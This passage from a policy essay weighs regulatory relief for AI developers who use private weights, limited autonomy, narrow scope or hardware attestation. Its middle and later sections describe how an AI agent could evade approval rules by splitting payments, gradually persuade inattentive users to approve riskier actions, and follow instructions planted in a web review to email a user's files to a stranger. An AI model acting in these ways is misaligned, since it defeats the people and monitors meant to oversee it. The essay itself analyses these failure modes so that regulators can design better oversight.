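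The relief for models does not cover those that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they plan to publish the weights.

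A model can be quite capable and still fall below the threshold. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per weight in use per training token. A model that uses 40 billion weights at a time and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. Distillation makes the threshold a worse guide to danger, because the student model acquires skills that another company paid to develop.

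The case for the EU's exemption is that openness brings scrutiny and competition. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without asking permission, and small companies can build on it without paying a rival. But the scrutiny is limited because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside can reproduce the model. They also found few studies of the economic benefits of advanced open-weight models, so they had to infer those benefits from research on open science and open-source software.

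In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that open-weight models deserve no exemption from safety criteria. He would require guarantees that the most capable systems are safe and controllable before anyone builds or deploys them. A developer could hardly guarantee control over a model that strangers will retrain. His position is fairly close to EU policy on the most dangerous models, since the Act gives those no open-source relief. The two differ more over models below the threshold, if some of these turn out to be dangerous.

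The EU's approach also makes sense as an exchange, because a developer that publishes a model's architecture and instructions has already supplied part of the information the documentation duties require. Publication doesn't replace safety tests, so the Act still requires them for models with systemic risk. A regulator could therefore excuse open developers from some paperwork and closed developers from some tests of misuse by strangers without contradicting itself.

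### Access in stages

Developers have options between keeping the weights private and giving them to everyone. Özcan and colleagues propose making models more open as evidence of their safety improves. Most models could remain freely available. For a model above a defined risk threshold, a developer could give the weights only to researchers whose identity and security it has checked, as some medical databases do with genetic records. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox that prevents them from copying the weights.

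Staged release gives the developer time to learn from a small group before making a decision it can't reverse. But each download adds another place the weights can leak from. If a developer shares them with 100 institutions, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sandboxed access avoids this problem and is closer to withholding than to release. A developer that offers it should probably be able to keep any relief it received for keeping its weights private, as long as the weights stay on its own machines.

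Özcan and colleagues also discuss ways to build protection into the weights, such as removing a model's dangerous knowledge or training it to resist later tampering. If these methods worked, whether a model is open or closed would matter less for safety. The methods are still at an early stage, and the group doubts they can yet withstand determined retraining.

### Who would benefit from relief

Relief for closed models could strengthen companies that are already dominant. If testing and documentation cost $2 million a year, they would take 20% of the revenue of an open-weight developer with $10 million in sales, but only 0.02% of the revenue of a closed developer with $10 billion. Excusing the closed developer would widen the gap. Small firms that build products on open-weight models would also suffer if fewer developers published such models.

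Supporters can correctly reply that a start-up can also keep its weights private at no cost, but a condition that requires only non-release offers the public little protection. Requiring strong security would protect the public more, but large companies can afford it most easily. Matching the required security level to the model's danger would help. A start-up with a modest model might qualify at level 2, which consists mostly of good standard practice, while the developer of a model with advanced hacking skills would need level 4 or higher.

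Open-weight developers have reason to suspect closed ones of lobbying for rules that suit them. But Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, describes the misuse of powerful models in cyber and biological attacks as a secondary concern. It worries more about authoritarian governments obtaining powerful AI, and thinks it makes no difference to that danger whether models have open weights. If that is right, relief for withholding weights wouldn't address what Anthropic regards as the main problem.

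### How long withholding limits a capability

Keeping one model's weights private limits access to its skills only until someone releases the weights of a similar model. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. If the lag for a particular skill is eight months, a two-year exemption would outlast the protection by sixteen months.

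Distillation can shorten the lag, because several of the companies named in the US advisory publish their own weights. A skill that an American developer withheld can therefore end up in a model that anyone can download for free. The agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The lag also differs from skill to skill. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model to prevent a wave of cyberattacks. Some researchers thought that smaller, openly available models could already do much of what Mythos could, citing work by the security firm AISLE on vulnerabilities that Anthropic had highlighted. This probably overstates how close the open models were, because finding a flaw is easier once someone has announced it. Even a short delay can be useful in computer security, since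 defenders may need only weeks to fix a flaw that an attacker would otherwise use.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already exempts signatories from its security measures for any model that is less capable than one anybody can download. Relief for private weights could work the same way and end when a comparable open-weight model appears. The developer might then object that testing its own model for misuse has also become pointless, since criminals can use the open one. It would be right about some skills, but that would be a reason to change the rule for all developers, whether or not they keep their weights private.

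### Private weights as collateral

Private weights do fairly badly on the five tests of good collateral. An outsider can see that a developer hasn't published its weights, but can't confirm that nobody has stolen them. Measuring a developer's security requires access to its systems, which RAND reportedly didn't have when it assessed OpenAI and Anthropic.

The developer also has sole control of the weights and could publish them in an afternoon. A regulator could require advance notice, or have an independent organisation hold one of the two keys needed to export them. Splitting the keys would prevent a hasty release, though a thief who accessed the weights while the model was running might not need either key.

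Enforcement is the weakest point of this ground for relief, because a regulator can't seize every copy of a leaked file the way a repo lender can seize bonds after a default. Restoring the developer's full duties after a leak would produce tests of a model it no longer controls. Penalties therefore have to apply earlier, when an inspector finds poor security but the weights haven't leaked.

Attempts to keep weights private are most likely to fail for the models whose theft would do the most damage. States will spend more to steal a more capable model, and its own hacking skills might help a thief who gains access to it. Ordinary misbehaviour doesn't remove the protection, because a model can give a customer dangerous advice without releasing its weights.

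Regular reassessment is possible but has to cover both the developer's security and the capabilities of the best open-weight models. An inspector could review both every year and whenever the developer releases a much stronger model. A developer with suitable security might then skip some tests of how easily outsiders could retrain its model, though it should keep a few in case the weights are stolen. It should still run every test of what customers can do through its service, because keeping the weights private doesn't affect that.

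## Limited autonomy and narrow scope as grounds for relief

Sandboxes and private weights put barriers around a model. A developer can also limit the product itself by making it wait for a person's approval or confining it to one kind of task. The most detailed proposal to reward such limits is in *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

### Strict liability with safe harbours

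Aguirre judges AI systems by three properties: autonomy (acting without human involvement), generality (handling many kinds of tasks) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). He thinks the most serious risks come from systems that are high in all three, so he would put their developers under a much harsher liability rule than usual.

Suppose such a system causes a $10 million loss. Under ordinary fault-based liability, the victim has to show that a particular company was careless. That is hard when several companies contributed to the system and nobody fully understands how it works. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the system caused the loss. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole $10 million from any of the responsible companies, which then split the cost among themselves. Courts already apply strict liability to explosives and, as Aguirre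 notes, to wild animals. Aguirre would also make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and let judges halt dangerous development.

A developer could return to fault-based liability through any of five safe harbours:

| Safe harbour | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Small | Computation at least ten times below the caps he proposes, so at most 10²⁶ operations in training and 10¹⁹ per second in use |
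| Weak | Performance roughly below that of a human expert at the system's intended tasks |
| Narrow | A fixed and quite limited set of tasks that the developer designed and trained it for |
| Passive | Very little ability, "even under modest modification", to act or complete complex tasks without direct human control |
| Guaranteed | Proof that the system is safe, secure and controllable, or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm |

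The developer writes a safety case, which a government agency or an auditor it accredits must approve. A developer claiming the "small" safe harbour needs only credible estimates of its computation. The total for a distilled model includes the computation that went into its teacher, which fixes a weakness in the EU's threshold.

Aguirre starts with liability because regulation is slow. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. As regulators catch up, his safe harbours would become lighter regulatory regimes.

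The safe harbours could save developers a lot of money. If a system causes $50 million of harm a year and victims can prove fault for a fifth of it, the developer pays $10 million under the ordinary rule and $50 million under strict liability, so avoiding strict liability saves $40 million a year. This gives developers a strong incentive to build more limited products, but an equally strong one to describe unlimited products as limited. If a developer deceives the auditor, victims still have to prove fault. A legislature could reduce this problem by cancelling the safe harbour whenever the harm itself disproves the safety case, for instance if a system described as passive took money from someone's bank account on its own.

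### Five tiers of regulation

Aguirre pairs the liability rule with five regulatory tiers:

| Tier | Which systems | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, and independent audits |
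| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus requirements such as a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones its developer never trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Aguirre would allow exceptions for especially dangerous uses. For example, an expert virology system should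 probably go in a higher tier even if narrow and passive.

Here is how three current systems might fare:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| Waymo's driverless cars | Strong | Weak | Debatable | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3, or RT-4 if it exceeds a cap |

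Waymo's tier depends on whether its cars drive as well as an expert, and the evidence from their record is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to classify because it compromised a well-defended simulated company network without human help. Nobody could currently guarantee bounded risk for such a model, so the scheme would keep today's leading products off the market. Aguirre would accept that result. He hopes companies will not build systems that combine all three properties until they can make them trustworthy.

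Some of his examples from March 2025 are out of date. He lists OpenAI's GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy. Hobbyists had been turning it into a crude agent since 2023, but those agents often got stuck, so the classification was defensible then. Developers now sell leading models as agents. He also lists Apple's Siri as a system without strong intelligence, but in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Siri. The same product name can therefore come to refer to a much more capable system. A regulator would have to classify a particular version with particular tools, and reclassify it after an upgrade.

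### Whether a chat model can be passive

The "passive" safe harbour seems to suit an ordinary chatbot, which only answers when somebody writes to it. But an engineer can turn a capable chat model into an agent in an afternoon, without changing its weights. The scaffolding needs only a short loop:

1. Send the model a goal, a list of tools and the format for requesting them.
2. Read the model's reply and look for a tool request.
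3. Run the requested tool.
4. Add the result to the conversation and send everything back to the model.
5. Repeat until the model replies that it has finished.

This is surely a modest modification, so a general model that can plan well fails the definition if customers can reach it through a programming interface or download its weights. Even a web page with a text box offers only partial protection, because a customer can write software that types into the box.

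Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a poor ability to plan, or "oracle" models that avoid questions about how to act. Both would be behavioural properties, which further training might undo.

The claim that a system is passive is easier to defend for a whole deployment than for a model. Staff use the hospital's drafting assistant through a text box on a disconnected machine, so an outsider cannot run it in an agent loop. The hospital's own engineers could, but they would have to change a system that an inspector has already seen. The developer could claim that this installation is passive without claiming anything about its model.

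A regulator would still have to decide how much modification is "modest". It could give independent testers a fixed budget, say two engineers, one week and $2,000 of computing, and see whether they can get the product to complete a set of many-step tasks on its own. The result would soon be out of date, because the same engineers can achieve more each year as public scaffolding improves.

### Attempts to measure autonomy

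*Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways to grade autonomy: by the tasks an agent can perform, by the agent's role or by the user's role. Feng and colleagues grade it by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
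| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. The European think tank interface suggests that classifying agents by autonomy could be a first step towards liability rules for them.

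An agent's autonomy level alone doesn't indicate how much harm it can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, which makes it highly autonomous but nearly harmless. Relief would therefore have to depend on the agent's tools as well as its level.

They also propose autonomy certificates, which set the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and environment. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent will stay at or below that level. The body runs its own tests and issues the certificate if the agent passes. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to reapply, though minor changes could go through faster.

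The tests would gradually add human help. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it succeeds often enough, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, a user starts granting or refusing permission, then offers advice, and so on until the agent reaches the required success rate. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

Tests that rate an agent's autonomy by how much human help it needs to succeed could wrongly grant regulatory relief to an agent that has wide powers but performs poorly. Such an agent may need help to succeed without needing permission to act. For example, Claude lost money when it ran Anthropic's vending machine. These tests might have given it a low autonomy level because it needed a person's help to make a profit, even though it set prices and gave discounts by itself.

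An inspector could instead read the scaffolding. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source toolkit for agents, without running any of them. Three researchers rated each application's code as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes:

| Attribute | Applications rated "higher" | Agreement between raters |
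|---|---|---|
| What actions the system can take | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| What surroundings it can affect | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Whether its agents' interactions have a set end | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Whether it consults a human | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Whether anyone can see what it does | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 means the raters always gave the same score and 0 means they agreed no more often than chance. That is respectable for a first attempt, but the raters agreed least about actions, the attribute that matters most for a claim that a system is passive. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add custom tools or a second toolkit, so a reviewer may miss the code that enables an action.

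The score for actions depends largely on whether the developer has explicitly disabled code execution. If not, the application counts as "higher", because an agent that can run code can do almost anything software can do. A developer could pass an inspection with code execution disabled, then enable it the next day by deleting a line.

The setting for human involvement can also mislead an inspector who finds only that an agent "always" asks a human. An agent set to ask for a person's input after every step may still continue after a delay without an answer if the developer has also set an automatic reply. In other applications, one agent consults a human while several others work unsupervised.

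Reading an agent's code is inexpensive and safe because nobody has to run the agent, but it can't reveal behaviour that emerges only in use. This is a smaller drawback for a structural claim, because the inspector only needs to establish which tools the agent has, not predict what it will do with them.

### Game characters and clinical software

California already gives relief for narrow scope. SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, requires operators to publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law excludes a video game chatbot if it can only give replies related to the game, cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and cannot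 keep up a conversation on unrelated subjects.

A shopkeeper in a fantasy game who picks from 200 written lines clearly qualifies for the exclusion, because an inspector can read all 200. A shopkeeper who runs on a language model instructed to talk only about swords may not qualify. The word "cannot" in the exclusion describes a structural property, whereas instructions only shape behaviour, and a persistent player may overcome them. The developer decides whether the exclusion applies, so a mistake may be discovered only when somebody sues.

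The exclusion also lets the scripted shopkeeper continue its usual sales dialogue when a player says they want to die. If a user tells a companion chatbot the same thing, its operator must refer them to a crisis service. A cautious developer might even hesitate to add a crisis message to the game in case it counted as discussing mental health. Narrow scope prevents the shopkeeper from encouraging self-harm, but it also removes a chance to help.

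Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, which frees the developer from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. It must also work with medical information, support professionals rather than patients, and not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.

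A program might recommend halving a drug's dose and display the patient's kidney test next to the guideline it applied. A doctor can check both in a minute. If the program showed only "halve the dose", the doctor would have nothing to check. Language models fall in between, because a model can write a convincing justification that had little to do with how it reached its answer. The doctor can still compare that justification with the guideline, so it may be useful even if it isn't an accurate account of the model's reasoning.

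The FDA has loosened its reading of the exclusion. In its 2022 guidance, it treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. In January 2026, it issued new guidance saying it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible because adding bad options to a list would not help anyone, although a single recommendation is also easier to accept without thinking.

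The exclusion requires that clinicians be able to review the software, but not that anyone measure whether they do. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%. Image-reading software wouldn't qualify for the exclusion, but the radiologists had the scans in front of them and could review the evidence as fully as the law could require.

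### Driverless cars and Waymo's freeway ban

California's permits for driverless cars apply only under specified conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather, which are called the operational design domain. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a manufacturer to certify that its cars are incapable of driving themselves outside that domain, a requirement that is close to a legal definition of a structural property.

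A developer has less to prove about a system that operates in a narrow domain. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that before a company can offer a commercial driverless service with ordinary cars, it must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and prepare a safety case. A company that leaves out freeways doesn't have to test its cars on them or cover them in its safety case. To expand later, it usually needs an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change that require a new approval, including a change in the days of operation.

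Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, added freeway trips for passengers in California in November 2025. Its cars drove into active construction zones in May 2026, and the company paused freeway rides and recalled its software. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company described more than a dozen such incidents to federal regulators. Waymo began to restore the service in late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

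On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, though it says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its service on city streets continued, at more than half a million rides a week.

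Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June show 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in similar conditions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

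These figures don't contradict the ban, because a rare danger may barely affect an average. If one mile in 10,000 runs through a freeway construction zone, 270 million miles include only 27,000 in such zones. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes over that distance is about 0.1, so a crash-free record there would be almost no evidence of safety. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, also told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so its older miles partly reflect a different product.

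Waymo's cars were inside their approved domain, which included freeways, when they failed to recognise a temporary closure. A car can stay off freeways by comparing its position with a map, but it has to detect and interpret cones, signs and police cars to stay out of a construction zone. The department effectively replaced a limit that depended on the cars' perception with one that depends on a map.

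The regulator was able to act six days after the first November incident partly because the new rules let it restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. It didn't have to choose between tolerating the problem and suspending Waymo's driverless service throughout California. AI regulators could use similar powers. If a payment agent started buying from fraudulent shops, a regulator could block its access to new sellers but let it keep paying regular bills.

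### When approval becomes routine

Many proposals for limiting an agent's autonomy rely on a person who approves its actions. The software that waits for the person's answer is a structural limit, unlike the person's judgement. Feng and colleagues point out that if a user can let an agent go ahead with a simple approval, the agent poses much the same risk as one that never asks. They leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" and whether a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

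Medicine offers some evidence of how people respond to repeated warnings. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of computerized drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct. But correct overrides also form a habit, because a person who has rightly dismissed fifty warnings will probably spend less time on the next one.

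Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a day and one of them is harmful. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each would need 33 hours, so they spend five seconds on each instead and finish in 83 minutes. If they catch 30% of harmful requests at that speed, the other 70% get through. Now suppose software approves routine requests and sends the reviewer only the 20 riskiest, which take 40 minutes at two minutes each. If 95% of harmful requests are among those 20 and the reviewer catches 90% of those, the arrangement stops about 86% of harmful requests (0.95 × 0.9).

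How much an approval requirement improves safety depends on how actions are selected for approval. If the model decides which of its own actions need approval, the limit is behavioural. A fixed rule outside the model, such as "ask before paying more than $50", is structural. An agent could get around that rule by splitting a $500 bill into ten payments, so the rule would also have to cover the day's total spending.

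Human approval can also shift blame. The legal scholar Tschider warns that humans in the loop may serve as liability shields. A company could tell a court that its product only made a suggestion and that a clerk chose to accept it, even if the clerk had only five seconds to decide. New York City's law on automated hiring tools leaves room for a similar argument, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion.

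A regulator could ask for evidence that reviewers reject the requests they should. Airport security agencies insert images of fictional weapons into luggage scans to keep staff alert and to measure how many they catch. An AI developer could similarly add fake requests to an approval queue that reviewers should reject but that do no harm if approved. Relief could then depend on the share that reviewers reject, which is much better evidence of safety than the existence of an "approve" button.

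### Limits on action as collateral

The payment agent illustrates how well limits on autonomy and scope meet the five tests of good collateral. Suppose its developer offers three protections: the bank's $50 limit and fixed list of shops, the customer's approval of each purchase, and an instruction to the model to buy only groceries.

An inspector can test the bank's limits by attempting a forbidden payment. They can also confirm that the agent waits for the customer's approval, but they need fake requests to find out whether the customer checks each request before approving it. The instruction to buy only groceries is easy to inspect, but it is hard to rely on because only behavioural tests can show how often the model follows it. The developer controls neither the bank's limits nor the customer's approval, but can rewrite the instruction at any time.

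Enforcement is fairly easy, because the bank can block the account within minutes and the customer can buy groceries some other way. The protections differ most in whether they fail when the model does. If a fraudulent website fools the agent, the agent may describe the purchase to the customer in the same misleading terms, and the customer will probably approve it. The instruction offers even less protection, because the website's text may cause the model to ignore it. That text doesn't affect the bank's check, because the bank only compares the amount and the shop with its list.

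All three need rechecking, but for different reasons. The bank's limits still apply when the model changes, but they could fail if the developer adds a second way to pay. Customer approval may weaken even if the software stays the same, as customers get used to clicking. The instruction needs retesting whenever the model changes.

The developer could reasonably skip most tests for large unauthorised payments because of the bank's limits. Customer approval might justify dropping a few more tests if reviewers catch nearly all the fake requests, and the developer would have to keep measuring how many they catch. The grocery instruction should not justify any relief by itself, but the bank's list could if it contains only grocers.

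## How a regulator could verify a structural claim

To test the bank's $50 limit on the payment agent, an inspector can attempt a $51 payment and watch the bank refuse it. That takes a minute, but it isn't yet a reason to grant relief. The agent may have a second way to pay, or the developer may add one after the inspector leaves. A structural claim raises three questions, and each needs different evidence:

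1. Is the property present?
2. Does it block the harm that the rule targets?
3. Is it still there next month?

At Pirbright, the answer to the second question was no, because the drains bypassed the filtered air and controlled doors.

### What each method can establish

| Method | Is the property present? | Does it block the harm? | Is it still there next month? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Only on the developer's word | Partly, by showing which routes the developer considered | No |
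| Code and configuration inspection | Yes, in the copy inspected | Partly, for routes that run through that code | No |
| On-site audit | Yes, including cables and locks | Partly, by attempting forbidden actions | Only with repeat visits |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, for software that the hardware has measured | No | Yes, if the regulator keeps asking |
| Continuous logging | Indirectly | Partly, by recording attempts and their outcomes | Yes, if the developer cannot alter the log |
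| Formal proof | No, because it concerns a description of the system | Yes, as far as the description is accurate | Until someone changes the system |

Document review is the weakest evidence that a property is present, but it can be quite good evidence about whether the property blocks the harm. A reviewer can search a network diagram for routes to the harm that the developer forgot. Code inspection can settle whether a program contains a limit, provided the inspector has the version that customers use, but it won't reveal a route that runs through another program.

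*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of overseeing AI hardware by how ready they are. Physical inspection is one of the few verification methods that governments could use today. But it takes a lot of labour, and an inspector sees the machine only on the day of the visit.

Logs cover the time between visits, but a month without outgoing connections may mean either that no connection is possible or only that the system's work did not require one. For the hospital's drafting assistant, a small program could test this by trying to reach an outside server every night. If the regulator owned that server, it would automatically learn of any successful attempt. The absence of an alert could also mean that the test program had been deleted, so somebody would have to check now and then that it was still running.

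### Remote attestation step by step

Many AI products run on rented computers in distant data centres, where frequent visits are impractical. Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about which software it is running, lets a regulator check from its own office. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. The procedure usually goes like this:

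1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. The regulator examines the software that the developer wants to run and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. When the machine starts, the hardware computes the hash of the software it is loading.
4. The regulator sends the machine a random number.
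5. The chip returns a signed report containing the hash and the random number.
6. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares both numbers with the ones it expects.

The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old report. The regulator could repeat the last three steps every hour to detect a restart with different software.

A valid report leaves out a lot, including the cables at the back of the machine and any second machine in the next room that runs the same model without restrictions. It also doesn't show whether the approved software blocks the harm, so a regulator that approves a flawed sandbox will still receive valid reports.

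The hardware can also fail, and Ansari treats SGX, an earlier Intel design, as a cautionary example because researchers repeatedly found ways to extract its secrets or disturb its calculations. Cloud companies sell trusted hardware mainly to assure customers that the host cannot read their data. A regulator has a harder problem, because the party it doubts may own the machine and have physical access to it for years. Ansari therefore thinks attestation that can withstand a state with physical access still needs research, although regulators could build on the commercial version fairly soon.

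### KNOX, a trial of attestation on AI agents

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, built a system that uses trusted hardware to give regulators a record of what an AI agent did. They call it a regulatory sandbox, although it is itself a technical boundary. From the EU's AI Act they derived four requirements:

- **Compliance:** the system checks actions against the law and stops departures from the user's task.
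- **Confidentiality:** regulators never see the model's weights.
- **Attestability:** the evidence reveals any tampering, and several regulators can check it independently.
- **Scalability:** the design works for several tasks and several agents at once.

Suppose a user asks an agent to collect product reviews from a website, summarise them and email the summary to a colleague. One review contains hidden text telling the agent to email the user's files to a stranger. This kind of attack, which hides instructions in material that a model reads, is a prompt injection. KNOX deals with it as follows:

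1. A planning model reads the user's request before the agent sees any outside material. It lists the expected actions in order, including the colleague's address, and the permissions each one needs.
2. A second model, the executor, does the work and proposes one action at a time.
3. A monitor compares each proposal with the plan and blocks the email to the stranger because the address doesn't match.
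4. The operating system separately restricts which files, connections and other resources the agent's tools can use.
5. The monitor records every action and every decision.

The record is hard to alter because each entry depends on the one before. If *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry *i* and *n*ᵢ is its position, the system computes

*c*ᵢ = hash(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *n*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ).

Deleting, changing or reordering an entry changes the final value, which the trusted hardware signs. A regulator can recompute that value offline. If everything matches, the regulator knows which models ran, what the plan permitted and whether the monitor checked each recorded action.

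The researchers tested three small open-weight executors on up to 400 simulated cases involving services such as Gmail and Slack:

| What KNOX checked | Violations it blocked | Permitted actions it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions against the plan | 100% | 100% |
| Requests to the operating system against a permitted list | 100% | 100% |
| Time limits and other stop conditions | 100% | 100% |
| Disclosures of personal data against privacy law | 82% to 100% | 90% to 96% |

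The checks with perfect scores compare an action with something definite, such as a list or a limit. Applying privacy law requires judgement, so KNOX uses another language model as the judge. With one executor, that judge let through 18% of the unlawful disclosures. A regulator could treat the checks that make exact comparisons as structural, but would have to test the judge like any other model.

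KNOX added less than 1% to running time, on top of the overhead of the trusted hardware itself, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. Overhead is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The trust assumptions are a bigger problem. A regulator has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, whose keys sign the evidence. The design does not protect against attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine, or against side channels, which are clues such as timing that can leak secrets from protected hardware. The simulated attacker could only plant text in outside material, so it was much weaker than a developer trying to deceive a regulator would be.

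In a set of 100 cases that included misbehaviour from inside a tool, the monitor alone stopped 74%, and adding the operating system's restrictions raised this to 100%. But the hardware's signature doesn't directly confirm that those restrictions were switched on. Duddu and colleagues describe a way to fix this and leave it to future work. Until then, a regulator would have to trust that the restrictions were on.

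They also suggest that regulators could approve an agent if the monitor blocks less than a set share of its actions. Approval would then depend on the agent's behaviour rather than on the structural safeguard, and the agent might attempt few forbidden actions in a trial but many more in use. For lighter regulation on structural grounds, whether the monitor stops forbidden actions matters more than how often the agent attempts them.

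### Guarantees built into AI chips

A more ambitious proposal would put the regulator's checks inside the chip's housing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests enclosing each AI chip with a second processor that monitors all the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the chip's secret keys and could disable the chip permanently. The second processor could sign statements about how the chip had been used, or enforce rules, such as letting a model run only on approved machines with its safeguards in place. That rule would give private weights much of the protection they now lack.

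Such a chip could count computation or keep weights encrypted, but it could not detect what people do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for flaws. The computation is the same whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by the US think tank IFP, explains why software alone would not be enough. In theory, a developer could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but for AI these remain "egregiously expensive". Without secure hardware, people can also tamper with many monitoring methods cheaply.

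The chips don't exist yet. Ansari classes them as needing research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years to reach wide use. If work began in December 2026, they would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Some of the benefits could arrive sooner, because some of the options in Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) retrofit existing hardware or change only its built-in software. But as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running for years with few guarantees or none. A regulator that accepted the new chips as evidence would still have to find out whether the developer also had old ones.

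Someone would also have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest randomly selecting one in every 1,000 finished devices to take apart or otherwise test. If an attacker adds 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten compromised devices, it is only about 1%. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may take just one compromised device, so sampling protects much better against secret large-scale training than against theft.

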